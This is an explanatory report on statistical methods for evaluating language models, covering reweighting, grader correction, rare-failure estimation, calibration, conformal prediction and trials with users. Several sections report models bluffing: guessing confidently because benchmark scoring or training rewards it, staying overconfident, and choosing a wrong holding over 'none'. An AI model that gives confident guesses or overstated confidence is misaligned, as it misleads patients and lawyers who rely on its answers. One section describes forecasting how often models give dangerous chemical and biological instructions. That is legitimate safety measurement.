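*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) did this with translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, for a total of 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by a risk score based on how unusual the passage's wording was, how much the translation differed from those of the other two models, and how far its meaning seemed to be from the original. The sample included the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from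 each of five lower-risk bands. Three stronger language models, which could consult an existing English translation, then decided by majority vote whether each sampled translation contained an error.

| Risk band | Translations | Sampled | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 49.6% | 248 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 16.8% | 1,478 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 12.4% | 1,153 |
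| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 10.6% | 985 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 9.4% | 874 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 10.0% | 929 |

The panel found errors in 544 of the 3,000 sampled translations, or 18.1%. The riskiest 500 translations made up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of the collection, so the results had to be weighted. The last column adds up to an estimated 5,667 translations with errors out of 46,479, a weighted rate of 12.2% (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 13.4%). Weighting lowered the rate of major errors, which materially change the meaning, from 6.9% to 2.9%.

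The imbalance reduced precision very little. A random sample of 3,000 would have given an interval of about the same width, but it would have contained only about 88 major errors, compared with 207 in Metzger's sample.

A hospital can use the same arithmetic to carry a test result over to its own patients. Say a triage model is wrong on 20% of emergencies, 10% of urgent cases and 5% of minor ones, and the test had equal numbers of each. Its raw error rate is 11.7%. At a clinic where 2% of messages are emergencies, 18% urgent and 80% minor, the expected rate is

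0.02 × 20% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.80 × 5% = 6.2%.

The lower figure should not reassure the clinic much, because the model still gets one in five emergencies wrong. The error rates for each stratum should appear next to the weighted average.

Reweighting assumes that the test cases in a stratum resemble those in use. It cannot account for a kind of case that the test left out, because there is no error rate to weight. A stratum with few test cases is also a problem if it gets a large weight. If 60% of a clinic's messages are in Polish and the test had 20 Polish cases, the error rate on those 20 cases gets 60% of the weight in the final figure.

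### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Metzger's 12.2% is the share of translations that a panel of language models would call wrong, which need not be the share that are wrong. If the evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the rate. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The grader will flag a share

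q = s × e + f × (1 − e),

and solving for e gives

e = (q − f) / (s − f).

If a grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, a flag rate of 13.5% implies a true error rate of (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is very sensitive to f when errors are rare. If the true false-flag rate in this example were 3%, the error rate would be about 12%, and if it were 7%, the error rate would be about 8%. For a model with a true error rate of 1%, the same grader would flag 5.85% of answers, and about 85% of those flags would be false. An uncertainty of two percentage points in f would then be larger than the error rate being measured.

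Metzger's data show how badly the correction can go wrong. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, personally judged 500 of the translations. The panel had caught 185 of the 190 that he considered wrong, or 97.4%, but it had also flagged 102 of the 310 that he considered valid, or 32.9%. Putting these rates into the formula gives

e = (0.122 − 0.329) / (0.974 − 0.329) = −32%.

An error rate cannot be negative. The result came out that way because Metzger had filled the 500 mostly with revealing cases, such as those where two sets of graders disagreed, so the panel's mistakes were far more common there than in the collection as a whole. He used the set to check the panel's judgement, not to estimate how common errors are. The false-flag rate over the whole collection must be much lower than 32.9%, since the panel flagged only about 12% of everything. If it were 5%, the true error rate would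 be about 8%, and if it were 10%, about 2.5%. The panel's 12.2% is therefore probably too high, but we cannot tell from the 500 judgements by how much.

Graders may also treat some models more kindly than others, for instance because they prefer a certain style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates a score into parts due to the model, the question, the grader and their combinations, and points out that extra questions do nothing to reduce favouritism by graders. The smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect is about

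1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

If favouritism has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a test with one grader cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5.5 points, even with a million questions. Four graders with independent preferences would halve that minimum. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also uses three runs per question, because a single run cannot separate random noise from real disagreement about particular questions.

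### Combining a few expert labels with many automated ones

Experts are accurate but expensive, and automated graders are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference uses both. The evaluator lets the automated grader mark a large set of answers, has experts and the grader mark a smaller random sample from the same source, and uses the smaller set to measure the grader's bias:

error rate = grader's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − grader's rate on the small set).

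For example, experts might check 1,000 answers and find 100 errors. The grader from the earlier example flags 135 of the same answers, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so it overstates the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. It flags 13.9% of another 10,000 answers. The combined estimate is 13.9% − 3.5% = 10.4%, with a margin of about 1.6 points. The experts' labels alone would give 10%, with a margin of about 1.9 points.

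That is a fairly modest gain from 10,000 automated judgements, equivalent to having about 1,400 expert labels instead of 1,000. The gain depends on the quality of the grader. With a grader that caught 98% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct answers, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 4,400 expert labels. A grader that often disagreed with the experts could make the basic estimate less precise than one from the experts' labels alone.

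The two methods rest on different assumptions. The correction formula can be carried over to a set of answers with a different error rate, provided the grader passes the same share of wrong answers and flags the same share of correct ones in both sets. Those shares may change, because a grader that catches crude errors can miss subtle ones. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need them to stay the same, but its expert-checked answers must be a random sample of the answers in question, or be weighted to match one. Either method would have given a misleading estimate if Metzger had used his 500 judgements unweighted.

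Both methods also rely on the experts being right. When the Macquarie doctor disputed many of the Mount Sinai team's reference answers, no amount of automated grading could have settled who was correct. Both methods need new expert labels whenever the grader changes or a new model makes kinds of mistakes that the grader hasn't encountered before.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. No failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Establishing a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

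The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 were variants of cases with the design effect of 8.5, they would count as about 35 independent trials, and the bound would be 8.5% instead of 1%. Grading errors also add work. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would raise about 1,500 false alarms in 30,000 trials, and experts would have to read all of them to confirm that there had been no failures.

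Even a bound of one failure in 10,000 may not be enough. If each of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users asked one question, that bound would allow up to 4,000 failures a day. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for all of ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen.

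### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a request which produces a safe answer today may have a small chance of producing a dangerous one tomorrow. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Even when no request in a test has produced a failure, some will have come closer than others, and the riskiest ones indicate what a larger set would contain. The method has four steps:

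1. Take a test set of perhaps 1,000 requests from the same source as those in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer requests.

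In practice, the exponent of the riskiest request's elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that probability is about one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest request in 100 and about one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or about one in 60, for the riskiest in 100,000.

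Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base models Anthropic developed them from. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and targets of 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

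The direction of the errors matters because a forecast that is too low falsely reassures people. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same source as the test requests, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. They also depend on only ten requests, so another test set could give quite a different line. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. Dangerous triage advice can be worded in many ways, so a hospital would instead have to run each message many times and grade every answer.

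### Steering the computation towards failures

Liu and colleagues work on the narrower problem of estimating the chance that a model gives a bad answer to one particular prompt. Reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by simply repeating the prompt may take about a million answers. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, devotes more computation to answers that seem likely to fail. It generates many answers in parallel, stops them at intervals, and sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to fail. It then copies answers in small, risky groups and discards some in large, safe ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

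Of 100 unfinished answers with equal weight, 98 might look safe and two risky. The method generates 50 continuations from each group. The safe continuations share a weight of 0.98 and the risky ones share 0.02, so each risky continuation has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the risky continuations end in failure and none of the safe ones do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or one in 500. Running 100 ordinary answers would most likely have produced no failures.

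Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, so bad grouping wastes computation but does not shift the average result. An unbiased estimate can still be far off, or zero, on a single run. In their experiments on several safety tasks, with small models and large modern ones, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain repetition.

Sorting the unfinished answers works best with signals from inside the model, which users of a commercial product usually can't see. The method also needs an automated grader to decide which finished answers count as failures. It covers one prompt at a time, so a hospital would have to repeat it for a representative sample of messages and average the results.

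Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If there are six levels, and the chance of reaching each one from the one before is one in ten, the chance of reaching the last is one in a million. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this method to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They used it to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word, or part of a word, over a specified range of inputs. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

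Multilevel splitting needs a statistical description of which activations normally occur, and its estimate will be biased if that description is wrong. It was tested against earlier methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. Some of the earlier methods search for inputs that trigger the event and often find none, which produces an estimate of zero. The strongest earlier method avoids zeros but tends to estimate too high. Multilevel splitting did better than that method on two of the models and about equally well on the third when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because of its upward bias.

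Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. But a four-layer model choosing one unlikely word is very different from a system recommending a dangerous treatment. Of the three approaches, only the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues directly concerns failures across many different requests to a commercial model, and it requires the test requests to resemble the real ones.

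### NIST's tests of general-purpose models

NIST has tested face matchers for decades and is now building similar arrangements for general-purpose models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST accepts cannot meet every evaluation objective.

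In August 2026 the institute published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests for their own purposes instead of relying on a standard one. Such tests suit a hospital or a court better than a general benchmark does, but the organisation has to collect the cases and the right answers itself.

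The NIST centre that produced AI 800-2 and worked on AI 800-3 also tests models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre's current name, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks its evaluations focus on. A lawyer cannot learn from these evaluations how often a model misdescribes a precedent.

The closest equivalent to the face-matching tests is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which another part of NIST launched in July 2026. NIST keeps the test data private, as it does its face photographs. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images:

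- Quantum dots: 641 trials in which the model judges how many dots, tiny structures that trap electrons, an electrical diagram shows.
- Genomics: 10,000 trials in which the model decides whether software has correctly identified the genetic variants in a small region of a genome.
- Public safety: 3,000 trials in which the model decides whether three video frames show evidence of a public safety event.

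NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first results, for one unnamed example model, with 95% confidence intervals. On the genomics test, the model's average error rate was 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572). This figure weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. If it is their plain average, a program that answered "yes" to every image would have had a lower error rate, 0.5.

The average also doesn't show the failure direction. A score of 0.56 could mean that the model got 56% of both kinds of case wrong, or that it got every case of one kind wrong and 12% of the other. The public safety test's score has the same drawback, although it weights the two errors differently. The model scored 0.069 on that test, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.104, so the upper end is more than three times the lower despite the 3,000 trials. Publishing the two error rates separately, as NIST does for face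 matchers, would let users apply their own weights.

Private data prevent memorised answers from inflating a score, but they do not make the test resemble any other use. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and suggest that some generalisation may become possible once there are many tests. The road map (NIST, 2026) envisages hundreds of tests. None of the first three covers triage, legal research or military targeting.

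Outside organisations can change that by supplying data. A hospital with a large set of private messages and agreed answers could offer it to NIST and receive measurements of leading models on its own task. In the first phase, however, NIST will accept very few new tests and will favour those that look easy to add and likely to have an impact.

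## Whether a model's stated confidence can flag its errors

A hospital that knows a model's error rate still does not know which of today's answers are wrong. With a risk score, it can send borderline cases to a doctor. A general-purpose model gives no score by default, so researchers use substitutes:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a score. Many commercial products do not reveal these probabilities, and in free text they reflect the choice of words as well as the facts.
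- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, in words or as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any product.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The user asks the same question perhaps 20 times and counts how often the most common answer appears. This costs about 20 times as much and misses errors that the model makes every time, like many of those on the eye charts.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement across 20 runs on 94 multiple-choice cases. It also tested a hybrid measure, which multiplied the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for that answer. The table shows each measure's AUC, which indicates how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

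| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models, but its stated confidence was barely better than random guessing at identifying its errors. With 94 cases, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the other differences between stated confidence and agreement could easily be due to chance.

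### Answering only the surer cases

In selective answering, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong. An evaluator ranks the answers by confidence and counts the errors among the most confident ones:

| Share answered | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
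| 40% | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 600 | 34 | 5.7% |
| 80% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A plot of the error rate against the share of questions answered ends at the model's ordinary error rate, where it answers every question. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 15%. If confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the error rate would stay at zero until the model had answered 85% of the questions. When this model answers 60% of the questions, it passes the other 400 to staff, who catch 116 errors but also redo 284 answers that were already right. The 34 remaining errors are harder to catch because the model was confident about them.

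The curve depends only on the ranking, so it measures discrimination, not calibration. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 85% would be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

### The Princeton agents

In the Princeton reliability study, whose results on repeated runs appear above, Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They chose this method because it is the only one available to most users of leading commercial models.

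Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An ECE of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points, but it does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

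Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench but not on the web research tasks of GAIA, where it worsened for some of the newest models. Accuracy was a poor predictor of discrimination. In Princeton University's GAIA results, the most accurate agent got 79.2% of tasks right and had an AUC of 0.57. The least accurate got 12.9% right and had an ECE of 0.62, but its AUC was 0.73.

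On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident. For most, answering only the cases they were more confident about reduced errors no more than choosing cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. On GAIA, most models could reduce their error rate somewhat by answering selectively, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one consistently underconfident.

A model's calibration can improve because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence does not fall. Princeton University's *taubench airline* pages report an accuracy of 60.3% and an ECE of 0.27 for GPT-5.2, and 79.5% and 0.11 for GPT-5.5. If both models were overconfident in every band, the ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, which puts their average confidence at about 88% and 91%. GPT-5.5 would then be better calibrated only because its accuracy was closer to its similarly high confidence. Its AUC was also higher,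 at 0.72 compared with 0.57, although 26 tasks are too few to measure AUC precisely.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved for almost all agents, because they were no longer marked wrong on tasks they had confidently got right.

### Medical and legal questions

In medicine, calibration varies by specialty. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

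| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, so the skin result is close to the best this test could detect.

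Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found this in strong models on questions that nobody could know the answer to. They stated 25% confidence, which stood for "I don't know", but guessed right far more than 25% of the time.

The options in an exam question normally include the right answer, but those considered in a real case may not. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, first asked five models 500 questions from the same exams in their usual form. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%. GPT-4o was overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 78%. Warning the models that information might be missing barely changed their confidence.

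The researchers then replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. GPT-5 was therefore worse at abstaining, but its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% in only 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A hospital that deferred every answer with confidence below 80% would have caught about three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers. It would probably also have deferred many right answers to ordinary questions, because GPT-5's average confidence on those was 81%.

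The wording of the new option may have discouraged the models from choosing it. A question can contain all the information a doctor needs even if the right answer isn't listed, and the accurate reply is then "none of these."

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used such an option in a legal test. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick what that case had held. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" became the correct answer. Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o mini) of these questions. The six were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings, so the largest models of late 2026 may do better.

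Demir also tested four decision models, which first appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text, so the user can again set a threshold. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct holding, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that had one. Gemini chose "none" in 4% of the questions that had a correct holding.

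Combining two models worked better than relying on either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The check removes 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. It is worth having if a wrong citation is at least slightly worse than an unnecessary review by a lawyer, which is surely true if the citation could reach a court.

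### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen by eye comes with no promise about how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one by returning a list of possible answers. Suppose a hospital wants a list of triage levels that omits the right one in at most 10% of cases:

1. Collect 999 past messages for which doctors have agreed on the right level. These are the calibration cases.
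2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the right answer fits the model's output. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right level.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. With n cases and an error target of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
4. For a new message, list every level whose score is at or below the cut-off.

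If the cut-off is 0.85, any level with a probability of at least 0.15 goes on the list. If the model gives a message 0.60 for "emergency", 0.30 for "24–48 hours" and 0.10 for the other two levels combined, the list contains "emergency" and "24–48 hours". The hospital might then ask a nurse to decide.

The method works because the score of the right answer for a new message from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 others. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, but its lists are longer.

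The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration. For any one set of 999 calibration cases, the share of lists that contain the right level will usually be between 88% and 92%. The guarantee applies to all lists together, not separately to the short ones that staff are most likely to trust. If half the lists contain a single level and all the misses are among them, one in five single-level lists is wrong.

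For free text, Mohri and Hashimoto published a version of conformal prediction in 2024 that deletes doubtful claims, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it. Software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that also contain it. Graders check the claims in 999 calibration answers. For each answer, the evaluator finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. The software then applies the 900th smallest of these cut-offs to new answers, deleting every claim that scores below it. At least 90% of the new answers should then contain no false claim.

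An answer also meets this standard if the software deletes everything in it. In medicine, deleting an uncertain but necessary recommendation could do more harm than leaving in a false one. Most of the severe errors that NOHARM found were omissions.

### When the guarantee fails

Suppose 90% of a hospital's calibration messages are in English and 10% in Polish, and the lists contain the right level for 93% of the English messages but only 63% of the Polish ones. The average is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, so the 90% guarantee holds even though Polish speakers get much worse lists. If the hospital then opens a clinic where half the messages are in Polish, the average falls to 78%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new messages don't come from the same source as the calibration messages.

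A weighted version of the method counts some calibration cases more than others. Here, each Polish case would count nine times as much as each English one, giving the two languages equal weight in the hospital's cut-off. This restores the 90% average at the new clinic if the Polish messages there resemble those in the calibration set. The rate may still be below 90% for Polish speakers and above it for English speakers. A separate cut-off for each language would fix that, but each language would then need enough cases of its own. With a 10% target, fewer than nine cases give no usable cut-off.

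Usually nobody knows in advance which differences matter. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives more weight to calibration cases closer to the new prompt. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the standard method's lists contained the right answer less often than the target rate when the subject changed. The weighted method came closer to the target, especially when the change was large.

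*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to. In a test on false statements by language models, the standard and adaptive methods both caught about the target share on average, but the standard method's results varied more from one mix of groups to another. The adaptive method's guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier, and the method can be more cautious than necessary when the mix of groups shifts only mildly.

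As with reweighted error rates, no weighting can help with a kind of case that is absent from the calibration set. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a further problem, a change of model. The cut-off comes from the old model's scores, so the hospital would have to run the calibration cases again after an update.

### Do scoring rules teach models to guess?

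Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. A model trained to imitate text will inevitably make some false statements, because it cannot always distinguish them from facts. According to the paper, these errors persist because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

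Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The one that guesses scores about 760 and makes about 240 errors. The one that abstains scores 700 and makes none, but ranks lower. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for false statements. A benchmark could, for example, deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tell the model so. Answering then pays only if

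p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0,

which is true when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The same fraction appears in the formula for net benefit, because both express how many right answers one error is worth.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument but adds that the systems that score a model's answers during training may also reward length and confidence regardless of accuracy. GPT-5's results on the medical questions without a right answer are consistent with training to do well on tests, since it became less confident but still picked an option four times out of five. Demir also attributes the legal results to rewards for guessing. However, one of the four decision models,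 which are meant to return probabilities that reflect their actual uncertainty, picked a wrong holding in 61% of the cases without a right one, more often than Gemini did.

The remedy also assumes that a model can act on a stated penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some support for this. One open model, Gemma 27B, used its internal confidence to decide whether to answer, and it abstained more often when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold. Without such instructions, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the best policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points for each point a correct answer gained, but a wrong citation or a missed emergency would warrant a far larger penalty. A model that abstains more often after reading a scoring rule has not necessarily followed it, a distinction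 that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws in its title. The model may be withholding answers that the rule favors giving.

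## Trials of people working with a model

In most high-stakes uses, a person reads the model's answer and then decides what to do. These decisions have an error rate of their own. If the model's advice is right in a share a of cases, then

decision error rate = a × (share of decisions that are wrong after right advice) + (1 − a) × (share that are wrong after wrong advice).

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases. If doctors err in 15% of those cases because they ignore its answer, and in 60% of the cases where the model is wrong, their error rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 19.5%, almost twice the model's 10%. If they erred in 2% and 30% of those cases instead, their error rate would be 4.8%, about half the model's. The model may also be right less often in use than in a test, because people leave out facts that a written test case includes. Measuring any of these effects requires a trial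 with users.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

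The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms and collected 600 answers in each. In three arms, people consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and they searched the users' conversations for relevant conditions.

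| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user: named a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Users of each model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing the course of action. About 43% of those choices were right overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

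Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those mentioned further symptoms later. More was lost from model to user. Relevant conditions came up in roughly 69% of the conversations but in under 34.5% of users' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users then listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

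The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected these answers between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone would help users. Models that ask more questions, as the models in the Macquarie team's triage test sometimes did, might recover some of the missing symptoms.

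### Clinicians at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and an internship treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule.

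*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a staged rollout in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, and 108 doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

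Those levels are uncertain because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Disagreement alone would not favour either group. A more serious problem is that the doctors saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters.

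At first, clinicians often ignored the warnings. Penda ran the tool invisibly for the control group to compare the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. That share began at 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards.

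Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

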